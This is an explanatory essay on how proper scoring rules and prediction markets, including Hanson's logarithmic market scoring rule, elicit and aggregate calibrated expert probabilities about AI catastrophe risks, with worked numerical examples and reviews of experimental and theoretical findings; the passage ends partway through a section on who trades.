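# Markets and scoring schemes for eliciting calibrated expert judgements on AI safety

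## What makes an expert's probability honest and calibrated?

Probability elicitation is the practice of asking experts for a numerical probability of an event that others can use in a decision. Since the 1950s, statisticians and economists have worked on ways to pay experts so that they earn the most by stating what they believe. The best-known methods are scoring rules and prediction markets. Scoring rules pay a forecaster according to the stated probability and the eventual outcome. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Decisions about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on these probabilities because many of the events in question have never happened, so there is no past frequency to use.

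If a ministry runs an unpaid survey asking two hundred researchers for the probability that an AI system causes at least a million deaths before the end of 2040, some of the answers will be less informative than they seem. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, a review of how economists measure beliefs, warn that unpaid respondents may make little effort and fall back on a default or a round number. They may also shade an answer to look good or to justify what they have done. A researcher whose employer sells AI systems has a reason to say 1%, and one who raises money for safety work has a reason to say 20%, even if both believe 5%. A third researcher may answer carefully and candidly but still have a poor sense of how often events she calls 5% likely happen.

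Payment can affect how careful experts are and whether they shade their stated probabilities away from what they believe. A rule that pays more for better forecasts also gives them a reason to look for new knowledge, though payment cannot itself supply knowledge that nobody has.

### Calibration, information and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single forecast cannot show this. If an AI disaster has not happened by the end of 2040, an expert who gave it 1% and one who gave it 30% can both claim to have been right. Checking calibration takes especially many forecasts when the probabilities are small. A forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect one to happen, but even if 2% is correct, two or more will happen about a quarter of the time. Fifty questions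 therefore do little to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 4%.

Forecasts can also be calibrated without being informative. Suppose that 20 out of 100 events happen. Anna knows this base rate and answers 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a decision-maker tell which events to worry about. Ben gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. He is calibrated too, and his forecasts are informative because they separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Carla sorts the events exactly as Ben does but rounds his 80% to 100% and his 5% to 0%. Her forecasts carry the same information as his but are badly overconfident.

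Accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, combines these two qualities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Anna averages 0.16, Ben 0.07 and Carla 0.08. Carla scores 0.01 worse than Ben because she is miscalibrated, but she still scores much better than Anna, who is calibrated.

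### Rules that pay for honesty

A report is honest if it equals the respondent's belief, whether or not that belief is well founded. A scheme is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice under stated assumptions. If those assumptions fail, honest reporting may not be the best choice. A scheme that pays according to the outcome also needs rules, fixed in advance, for declaring how the question came out. This declaration is called the resolution. For the 2040 question, the rules must settle what it means for an AI system to cause a death (does a war count if both sides use AI to pick targets?) and whose death count to use. Two experts who read the rules differently can give different probabilities even if they agree about AI.

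A proper scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability against the outcome and gives the best expected score to one's true belief. The Brier score has this property, and the proof is short. Let p be the belief and q the report. The event happens with probability p, for a loss of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a loss of q². The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

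The respondent cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report minimizes the expected loss. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.25 for a report of either 0.5 or 0.9. The economist Healy reaches the same answer in his lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods* (revised March 2026) by setting a derivative to zero.

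The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) notes that a forecaster who believes p but reports q loses, in expectation, an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Robin Hanson's automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule, applies this score to a succession of traders.

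A linear penalty, which is the distance between report and outcome without squaring, is not proper, though it may seem the natural choice. If a respondent believes the probability is 0.7 and reports q, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls until q reaches 1, so the respondent does best to claim certainty. In general, as Healy shows, the best report under a linear rule is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

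| Report, when the belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The choice between the two proper rules matters most for rare events. If each unit of score is worth $100, an expert who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% loses, in expectation, less than one cent under the Brier score and about $1.41 under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms). But under the logarithmic score, reporting 0 for an event that then happens incurs an infinite loss, which nobody can pay, so an organiser has to forbid extreme reports or cap the loss.

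### How payment distorts reports even under a proper rule

The proofs above assume that respondents care only about their expected score, but most people also care about risk. Healy, following the statistician Leonard Savage, explains a proper rule as a menu of bets. For example, a menu might offer a choice of $100 if the event happens, $100 if it does not, or a certain $75. A person who cares only about average winnings takes the first bet if they think the event is more than 75% likely, the second if they think it is less than 25% likely, and the certain $75 in between. Adding more bets narrows these ranges, and a rule like the Brier score amounts to a menu with a different best bet for every belief. However, a cautious person who thinks the event is 80% likely may well take the certain $75, and the payer will then wrongly infer a belief of 75% or less.

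Risk aversion pulls reported probabilities toward 0.5. Suppose the payment is one dollar minus the Brier loss, and the respondent's utility is the square root of the payment, a common textbook model of risk aversion. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 then does best by reporting about 0.65, and someone who believes it is 0.9 does best by reporting about 0.83. Healy's three remedies are keeping the payments small, estimating each person's attitude to risk and correcting for it, or paying in chances of winning a fixed prize.

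Winner-take-all contests, by contrast, can push forecasters to exaggerate. Frongillo and Waggoner note that such prizes distort the incentive to forecast accurately. Suppose ten forecasters all believe 0.7 about a single event, the best Brier score takes the only prize, and a lottery breaks ties. If all ten report 0.7, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 0.71 instead, that person wins whenever the event happens, which is a 70% chance, so the others have reason to go higher still. One stable outcome is for seven people to report 1.0 and three to report 0, because each again has a one-in-ten chance and nobody gains by changing their report alone. More elaborate contests can restore the incentive to report honestly, and Frongillo and Waggoner credit Witkowski and colleagues with a design that did so in 2018.

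### What people do when they see the incentives

The binarized scoring rule, which pays respondents in chances of winning a prize, became the favoured answer to risk aversion. A respondent who reports q wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people behave as the theory predicts. Over ten rounds, undergraduates in a Pittsburgh laboratory saw on a screen the chance that a random draw would pick a red urn over a blue one (2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten), and then reported how likely red was. They could win a prize of $8. Because participants had been shown the right answer, the experimenters could count any other answer as false. Every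 participant read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but groups of about sixty differed in how much else they learned about the payment.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance was not 5 in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exact winning chances for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
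| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives in full made reports less truthful. In another group, where participants saw their chances of winning only after each round, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds. In the group with full information, when the true chance was away from one half, 54% of false reports lay between the true chance and one half, and 33% lay between the true chance and the nearer extreme. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

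The arithmetic of the rule suggests why. With a true chance of 0.8, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 0.7 wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. The participant gives up five percentage points in the likely case, gains fifteen in the unlikely one, and loses only one overall. Some students said afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Risk aversion, the older explanation for such hedging, does not fit, because the rule should be immune to it and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the lotteries without mentioning beliefs, and most failed to pick the one with the best overall chance.

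By the same arithmetic, the problem is worse for rare disasters. A respondent who believes 1% and reports 11% lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, worth eight cents on an $8 prize, but raises their chance of winning if the disaster happens from about 2% to 21%. The experiment tested nothing lower than 2 in 10, so we can only infer that people would hedge this way at 1%, but an expected loss of eight cents would do very little to stop them.

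Researchers disagree about how far the result generalises. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirm the pull to the centre, but they reanalysed the original data and ran no new experiment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, extend the criticism to the most popular elicitation methods in general. By contrast, Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, had participants answer alone and also in pairs who talked by text chat, and found little sign in the chats that anyone planned to misreport. On the easiest question, the share of red marbles in a jar, 96.6% of individuals who saw the binarized rule's incentives answered correctly, against 92.1% of those who did not. Healy and Kagel attribute the difference from the Pittsburgh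 result to the interface. They ask readers not to say that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate, because their study used typed answers instead of a slider and differed in several other respects.

In one of their side experiments, they paid sixty people by the improper linear rule, under which claiming certainty was the most profitable answer. About 90% of individuals still gave the correct 60% for the jar, which makes it hard to credit proper rules with the honesty that experimenters observe under them. Charness and colleagues' review of the wider literature is compatible with this result. They conclude that unpaid answers do about as well as complex paid methods, and they expect simple paid methods to do better, though these have had few direct tests. Danz and colleagues read the earlier evidence as favouring payment. Neither reading settles much about AI experts, because students guessing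 at urns have no career or cause that depends on their answers.

The two camps disagree less about practice than their headlines suggest. Both sets of results support telling respondents, truthfully, that honesty maximises their expected reward, and keeping the payoff figures off the screen where they answer. Healy and Kagel would also replace the binarized rule with a price list. In each of a hundred rows, the respondent chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a stated chance, which is 1% in the first row, 2% in the second, and so on. One row, drawn at random, decides the payment. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely should choose the prize that depends on the event up to row 70 and the stated chance after that. Switching at any other point leaves them with the worse option in some row. This method only requires respondents to prefer the better option in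 each row, which is a weaker assumption than the binarized rule needs.

### How AI safety questions differ from urns

An experimenter can open the urn and pay within the hour, but a forecaster who answers the 2040 question in 2026 must wait fourteen years to be paid. A modest payment that far off gives the forecaster little reason to think hard today.

Other questions never get a checkable answer, such as whether a well-behaved model has hidden aims, or how likely a disaster was when none occurred. Observable proxies help only in part. Healy's *Incentive Compatible Experiments* gives the example of a vaccine trial with one patient. One researcher thinks the vaccine is equally likely to be perfect or useless, and another is sure that it works half the time. Both give the patient a 50% chance of staying healthy, so no payment based on that patient can distinguish their beliefs. A payment based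 on two patients can, because the first researcher gives a 50% chance that both stay healthy and the second gives only 25%. Where no outcome will ever be observed, some schemes pay experts by comparing their reports with one another.

If a disaster would leave nobody alive to pay forecasters, they can collect only if it doesn't happen. Their most profitable forecast is therefore a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

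Some experts also have a stake in the probability they report. Under a Brier score worth $1,000 per unit, an expert who believes 5% and reports 1% loses only $1.60 in expectation. An employer's goodwill, a grant or the fate of a regulation can easily be worth more than that.

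## How does a prediction market turn many opinions into one probability?

A ministry that pays two hundred researchers by a proper scoring rule still has to combine their two hundred probabilities. A simple average gives careless and well-informed researchers equal weight. In a prediction market, the researchers combine their estimates themselves by trading. Anyone who thinks the current price is wrong can expect to make money by correcting it, and those who are surest have reason to stake the most.

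### Contracts and order books

The standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. It is worth 30 cents on average to a trader who believes the probability is 30%. She expects to gain 8 cents by buying it at 22 cents, or 10 cents by selling it at 40 cents. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in its introduction to these markets, a person wants to buy or sell unless the price matches their own probability estimate.

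A trader who doubts that an event will happen can sell a contract on it without already owning one. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange for bets on American elections, she can buy a pair of contracts for $1. One pays if the event happens and the other pays if it does not, so the pair is always worth exactly $1. She then sells the first contract and keeps the second.

Many exchanges run on an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the book holds offers to sell 50 contracts at 22 cents, 100 at 25 cents and 100 at 31 cents. The trader who thinks the probability is 30% buys the first 150 for $36 and expects them to pay $45. She stops there because the next contract costs 31 cents, which is more than she thinks it is worth. If she then offers to buy more at 29 cents, the best offers are 29 and 31 cents, and a newcomer can read the price as about 30%.

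*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) describes a theoretical weakness in this exchange of offers. Whatever one trader wins on an order book, another loses. If all traders are rational, care only about their average winnings and started from the same beliefs, then an offer to sell at 22 cents suggests that the seller has information that the contract is worth less. The buyer lowers her own estimate and declines, and by the same logic nobody trades, however much their information differs. Real exchanges avoid this problem when some people trade for reasons other than information. A sponsor who wants the traders' information can also avoid it by putting money into the market.

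### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adds that money through an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to buy and sell. The market maker is based on a scoring rule that traders share. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one if they pay the previous forecaster's score, and they then collect their own. This is an ordinary scoring rule when there is only one participant and behaves like a market when there are many. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, had already proposed this combination as a remedy for markets with too few traders.

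In practice, traders buy and sell contracts. Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold, and let b be a positive number that the sponsor chooses. The formula keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(q_i/b),

and charges each trader the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of a contract on outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

The prices always add up to 1. Buying a contract raises its price and lowers the others, and a larger b makes the price move less for each contract bought.

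In a market on a yes-or-no question with b set to 100, both prices start at 50% because nobody holds any contracts yet. A trader who thinks yes is 80% likely buys yes contracts until their price reaches 80%.

| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Yes contracts held | 0 | 138.6 |
| Cost function C | $69.3 | $160.9 |
| Price of yes | 50% | 80% |

She pays the difference in C, which is $91.6, or about 66 cents per contract, because the price rises as she buys. If the event happens, she collects $138.6, for a profit of $47.0. Otherwise she loses the $91.6. Given her belief, her expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or $19.3. It would have been $16.7 if she had stopped at 70%, and $14.8 if she had continued to 90%.

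These gains and losses equal b times the change in the market price's logarithmic score. Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives b ln p_i = q_i − C(q). When a trader buys contracts on an outcome that then occurs, q_i grows by the amount they pay out and C grows by the amount she paid, so her profit is the change in b ln p_i. In the example, she gains 100 ln 0.8 − 100 ln 0.5 = 47.0 if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the change in the price of no gives 100 ln 0.2 − 100 ln 0.5 = −91.6. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) concludes that a trader in such a market faces a logarithmic scoring rule at every moment. Her expected gain of $19.3 is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and the price before she traded.

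Suppose a second trader believes the probability is 60%. He sells 98.1 yes contracts to the market maker for $69.3. If the event happens, he loses $28.8 overall, and if not, he keeps the $69.3. The sponsor pays the two traders a net total of $18.2 if the event happens, which is 100 ln(0.6/0.5), and makes $22.3 if it does not. The sponsor's total depends only on the opening and closing prices, because the sponsor pays each intermediate score to one trader and collects it from the next. Hanson's design therefore lets any number of people trade any number of times at no extra cost to the sponsor.

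The same cancellation limits the sponsor's loss. With n outcomes and equal opening prices of 1/n, the sponsor loses the most when the price of the true outcome rises to 1, and that loss is b ln n. For the market above, the maximum is $69.3. Multiplying b by ten raises the maximum to $693 and also multiplies the reward for every correction by ten, so b reflects how much the sponsor is willing to pay for information.

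The limit of b ln n applies only when the opening prices are equal. For any opening price, *LOPMM* (2026) gives the loss as b ln(closing price / opening price), where both prices are for the true outcome. If a sponsor thinks an AI accident has a 5% probability and traders eventually learn the answer for certain, opening the market at 5% has an expected cost of about $20. Opening at 50% would cost $69.30 whether or not the accident happens. Hanson shows that sponsors minimize their expected cost by opening at their own belief. But if the accident happens, the sponsor who opened at 5% can owe up to 100 ln 20, or about $300.

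The logarithmic rule also handles combinations of questions well. A market on all four combinations of two yes-or-no questions costs at most 100 ln 4, or $138.6, the same as two separate markets. The combined market also lets traders bet on one event conditional on another, such as an accident given that a licensing law passes. Hanson proves that such a bet leaves the probability of the law unchanged, and that with three or more outcomes only the logarithmic rule has this property. But computing the prices gets harder as the number of questions grows, and in the worst case it is intractable.

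### When the price gathers what everyone knows

Each trader who moves the price to her own belief and then leaves is reporting that belief honestly under a proper scoring rule. Her honesty does not guarantee that the final price reflects everything the traders collectively know, and the question is more complicated when they can trade more than once.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if two fair coins match, and Alice sees one coin while Bob sees the other. Together they know the answer, but neither can learn anything about it from one coin alone. Both honestly estimate the probability at 50%, and the price never moves from there. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) uses an equivalent example to define the contracts for which this deadlock can occur. A contract is separable if, whatever the odds of the possible states of the world, whenever its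 value is uncertain, at least one trader might have private information that makes her estimate differ from the price. The matching-coins contract is not separable. A contract that pays only if both coins land heads is separable, as is any contract that pays in exactly one state of the world or whose value is a sum of the traders' signals.

Ostrovsky proves that for separable contracts the price converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information. This holds even if there are few traders, each knows only part of the information, and they plan ahead. It also holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own. To prove this, he considers an onlooker who sees only the trades and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still in doubt, separability would mean that some trader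 could profit by correcting the price, and could still do so in every later round. A profit-maximising trader would not pass that up, so the doubt must disappear. For contracts that are not separable, he shows that some starting beliefs allow an equilibrium in which the price never moves.

The theorem assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) find that a small change in what traders privately know can make a separable contract inseparable, which breaks the result, but that letting traders acquire further signals restores it. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) find that when traders have only a vague idea of the odds and dislike betting under that uncertainty, a market in a separable contract can fail to combine their information, and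 an uninformed market maker's opening price can influence the final price. Their laboratory experiment supports this. Experts may well have similarly vague beliefs about unprecedented AI events.

Prices that eventually converge may also do so slowly. Chen and colleagues found that whether traders immediately reveal what they know depends on how their pieces of information are related. In the table below, b is again 100 and both traders move the price to their honest estimate. In the first case, two auditors test the same AI system for a flaw that it has with a probability of 50%. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the tests err independently whether or not the flaw is present. In the second case, Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the contract pays if both are heads.

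| What the two traders know | Expected profit of whoever trades first | Expected profit of whoever trades second |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same system | $19.3 | $12.6 |
| Two coins that must both be heads | $21.6 | $34.7 |

The auditors' signals are independent given the outcome and reveal some of the same information, so the second result is worth less once the first is public. Each auditor therefore wants to trade first. Chen and colleagues prove that in all such cases the only equilibrium is for everyone to bet honestly and immediately. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) identifies these as the cases in which standard prediction markets are known to reward honesty.

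The coins are independent of each other, and their values together determine the outcome. Bob's coin becomes more valuable once he knows Alice's, so both would rather wait. If the order of trading is Alice, Bob, Alice, then Alice earns $21.6 on average if she bets honestly in her first turn and $34.7 if she reveals nothing until Bob has finished. Gao, Zhang and Chen show in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that this pattern is general in markets with a fixed number of turns. A trader whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished trading.

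Alice might do better still by lying. Suppose that the market allows prices between 1% and 99%, that her coin is tails, and that Bob assumes her trades are honest. If she honestly moves the price from 25% to 1%, she earns about $28. If she instead raises it to 50%, she loses about $41 on that trade, but half the time Bob has heads and, thinking that both coins are heads, moves the price to 99%. Alice then sells it back down to 1% for a gain of about $460. On average the bluff earns her $189. A sensible Bob would expect the bluff and discount her trades, so she could not count on this profit, but the incentive to bluff still rules out an equilibrium in which everyone bets honestly right away.

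This is consistent with Ostrovsky's theorem. The both-heads contract is separable, so trading must eventually reveal the information, but Chen and colleagues show that when trading can go on without limit, no equilibrium reveals all of it within a finite number of trades. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2010 laboratory study by Jian and Sami found the predicted behaviour when participants knew the order of trading in advance. AI safety questions include both kinds. Several teams testing one model resemble the auditors. When a question depends on whether a company will release a system and a regulator will allow it, people who know about one or the other are closer to Alice and Bob.

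Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades. If Alice's second turn paid 40% less than her first, waiting would earn her $20.8, and she would no longer gain by holding back her information. They prove that with this discounting, the price approaches the full-information value exponentially. The drawback is that traders also earn less for news that really does arrive late, and much of the news will arrive late on a question that stays open for years.

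### When traders simply disagree

If people share a common prior, they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, and a price that reveals what others have seen leads them to agree. But AI experts may still disagree after hearing all of each other's evidence. The price is then a compromise between their opinions that depends on how much money each expert is willing to bet.

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed how far the market price can lie from traders' average belief. His traders have fixed budgets, treat the price as given and care only about average winnings. Each therefore spends the whole budget on yes contracts if the price is below her belief, and on no contracts if it is above. Suppose a hundred traders have $100 each, and ninety of them believe the probability is 2% while ten believe it is 60%. At a price of 10%, the ten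 buy 1,000 yes contracts each at 10 cents, and the ninety buy about 111 no contracts each at 90 cents. Each side then holds 10,000 contracts, so the market balances at 10%, although the average belief is 7.8%.

If the ten become certain, the average belief rises to 11.8%, but the price stays at 10% because they were already betting everything they had. If their belief instead drops to 11%, the average falls to 2.9% and the price is still 10%. In this model, the price depends only on how much money is bet on each side. Manski derives the general rule that, when budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. From a price π we can then infer only that the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π². For a price of 50%, this range is 25% to 75%. For a price of 5%, it is 0.25% to 9.75%. The second range is narrow in percentage points, but its upper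 end is 39 times its lower end, and that ratio matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that few people bet everything they have on a small advantage. They gave their traders logarithmic utility, under which each further dollar is worth less the more one already has. Such a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

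y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts at price π, and sells if the number is negative. Demand now rises in proportion to the gap between belief and price. Setting total demand to zero makes the price equal to the average belief, provided that wealth is unrelated to belief. In the example with ninety sceptics, the price is exactly 7.8%.

The price depends on the traders' attitude to risk. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a trader's caution about a given bet does not depend on their wealth. For such traders, the demand formula in the same paper gives a price whose log-odds equal the average of the traders' log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), instead of a price equal to the average of their probabilities.

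| How the hundred traders bet | Price |
|---|---|
| Whole budget on the favoured side | 10.0% |
| Logarithmic utility | 7.8% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 3.0% |

Each trader's opinion is the same in every row. Risk aversion lowers the price here because the log-odds scale stretches differences near zero. The ten traders who believe 60% are nine times as far from 7.8% as the sceptics are in percentage points, but only twice as far in log-odds. A single risk-averse forecaster under a scoring rule shades her report towards 50%, so the same trait can move a reported probability and a market price in opposite directions.

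The hundred traders are a difficult case because their beliefs fall into two widely separated groups. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within about one point of the average belief for every kind of trader except Manski's. They also looked at the 2004 American presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Across the risk attitudes and distributions of belief they tried, the average belief consistent with both the price and the polls was between 54% and 59%.

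Wolfers and Zitzewitz's largest body of evidence is a free contest in which about 1,320 players per game gave probabilities for American football results under a quadratic scoring rule. Market prices for the same games were close to the players' average belief, and where they differed, the prices were further from 50%, as one would expect from cautious traders. But the contest players were not the market traders, and before making the comparison, Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the roughly 40% of players who had reported 0 or 100% for at least a tenth of the games. People also get plenty of practice at predicting football and have few reasons to disagree deeply about it.

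The two sides agree on the mathematics. Manski accepts in a postscript that logarithmic utility makes the price a budget-weighted average of beliefs, and concludes that in general the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less dependable when they are near $0 or $1, when beliefs are widely dispersed, or when something restricts trading. A market on an AI catastrophe could easily meet all three conditions, in which case Manski's caution is the better guide.

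*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave a different reply. It argued that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief, only that it predicts events well, which Manski had not challenged. This is a fair defence of election markets, which have a long record to check. It is weaker for an event that has never happened, where trust in the price has to rest on the traders' reasoning and information. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) criticises prices for showing what a crowd believes but not why, and proposes a market that also pays traders for submitting evidence.

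### Budgets and hedging

Richer traders have more influence on the price. If the ten believers in 60% have $1,000 each and the ninety sceptics still have $100 each, the price under logarithmic utility rises from 7.8% to 32.5%, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting may be an advantage, since good forecasters grow rich and bad ones lose their money. But that takes many settled bets, and on a question that settles once, in 2040, wealth may reflect a trader's salary or shareholdings more than forecasting skill.

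Limits on betting cause the opposite problem by keeping confident traders from betting enough to correct a wrong price. PredictIt, an American political market, once capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract, and Astral Codex Ten estimated that it would take about $85,000 to correct the site's lean towards conservative candidates. When confident traders all hit the same limit, they behave much like the traders in Manski's model, and the price depends on how many are on each side.

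People may also want a contract that isn't underpriced, because it insures them against a loss. Hanson notes that most financial markets exist for this kind of hedging. Wolfers and Zitzewitz exclude it from their model by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market. Suppose every trader believes an AI accident has a probability of 5%, and each would lose half their wealth if it happened. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the wealth, so a contract that pays $1 if the accident happens is worth more than 5 cents. If everyone is in this position, the odds implied by the price are twice the odds traders believe, or 2 × 5/95, which gives a price of 9.5%. If the event would instead double everyone's wealth, a dollar would be worth half as much after it, and the price would be 2.6%.

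| Effect of the event on traders' wealth | Price when everyone believes 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone loses half | 9.5% |
| Half the traders lose half, the rest are unaffected | 6.6% |
| Half the traders lose half, the rest gain the same amount | 5.0% |
| Everyone's wealth doubles | 2.6% |

Opposite exposures cancel, as the third row shows for traders who start with equal wealth. Hedging moves the price away from belief when the event affects the traders' total wealth. It therefore has little effect on a market on a football match, but in a market on a disaster that would hurt nearly everyone, it may push the price well above the probability anyone believes. The sponsor can easily correct for this if it knows how much the traders stand to lose and how they feel about risk, but it can't infer either from the price. A price of 9.5% could come from traders who believe the probability is 9.5% and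 have nothing at stake, or from traders who believe it is 5% and are buying insurance.

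## What happens when few people trade or the answer is years away?

A trader can correct a wrong price only if somebody takes the other side of her bet. In a thick market, which has enough traders and money that one trade barely moves the price, she finds a partner at once, and others soon correct her if she is wrong. In a thin market, one careless buyer can set the price for weeks, and a careful trader may earn too little from correcting it to make the effort worthwhile. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) claims that both theory and practice support the view that more bettors make markets more accurate.

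Markets with few traders tend to stay that way. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay on forecasting AI's economic effects, explains that traders in such a market cannot buy or sell without moving the price against themselves. They therefore stay away, and without them the price never becomes informative.

### Why an offer to bet is a warning

Chen and colleagues' warning that rational traders may refuse each other's offers also applies beyond order books. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that rational people who differ only in their private information have no reason to bet with each other, however trading is organised. Their no-trade theorem assumes that nobody likes risk for its own sake and that nobody needs the trade for another purpose, such as insurance. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how to interpret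 evidence, as people with a common prior do. Everyone must also know that all the others are willing to trade, know that the others know this, and so on.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, after each person has received some private information, they all accept a trade that benefits at least one of them. Before receiving the information, they could have agreed to make this trade whenever such a situation came up and to do nothing otherwise. That agreement would have left nobody worse off on average and at least one person better off, so they had a reason to trade before they learned anything. This contradicts the assumption that they had none.

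In a version of Milgrom and Stokey's worked example adapted to AI, Dana and Evan consider an even $1 bet on whether a model will fail an audit, with Dana betting that it will. A preliminary test has five possible results.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Chance that the model then fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

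Neither sees the exact result. Dana can tell only whether it was "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Evan can tell only whether it was 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Suppose it was 3. Dana knows it was 3 or 4, which makes failure two-thirds likely. Evan knows it was 2 or 3, which makes a pass two-thirds likely. If neither thinks about the other's reasons, both will gladly bet.

But Evan would refuse if the result were 1, because he would know that failure was 80% likely. So if Dana sees "1 or 2" and Evan accepts, the result must be 2 and she will probably lose, which means she should refuse. She should also refuse if she sees 5. By the same reasoning, Evan should refuse when he sees "4 or 5", since Dana's acceptance would leave only 4. Dana, who actually sees "3 or 4", can infer that Evan will accept only if the result is 3, which gives each of them a 50% chance of winning. If she dislikes risk even slightly,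 she declines, and so does he. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he didn't want to join any club that would admit him.

People who start with different opinions can still bet on them. But once they have made all the bets they want, new private information gives them no further reason to trade, provided they agree on what it means. AI experts often interpret evidence differently. A sceptic and a pessimist may draw opposite conclusions from the same test result, which gives them more to bet about than the theorem assumes.

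Milgrom and Stokey show that a price exists that would reveal everyone's private information without a single trade. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that this assumes every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form. The objection is a good one, but a market's designer can still learn from the theorem that somebody needs a reason to trade besides information.

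### Who takes the other side

On the big exchanges, amateurs often take the other side of a trade. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading prediction markets, together handled $53 billion of trading in July 2026, and sport was by far the most traded topic on both (Pew Research Center, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026).

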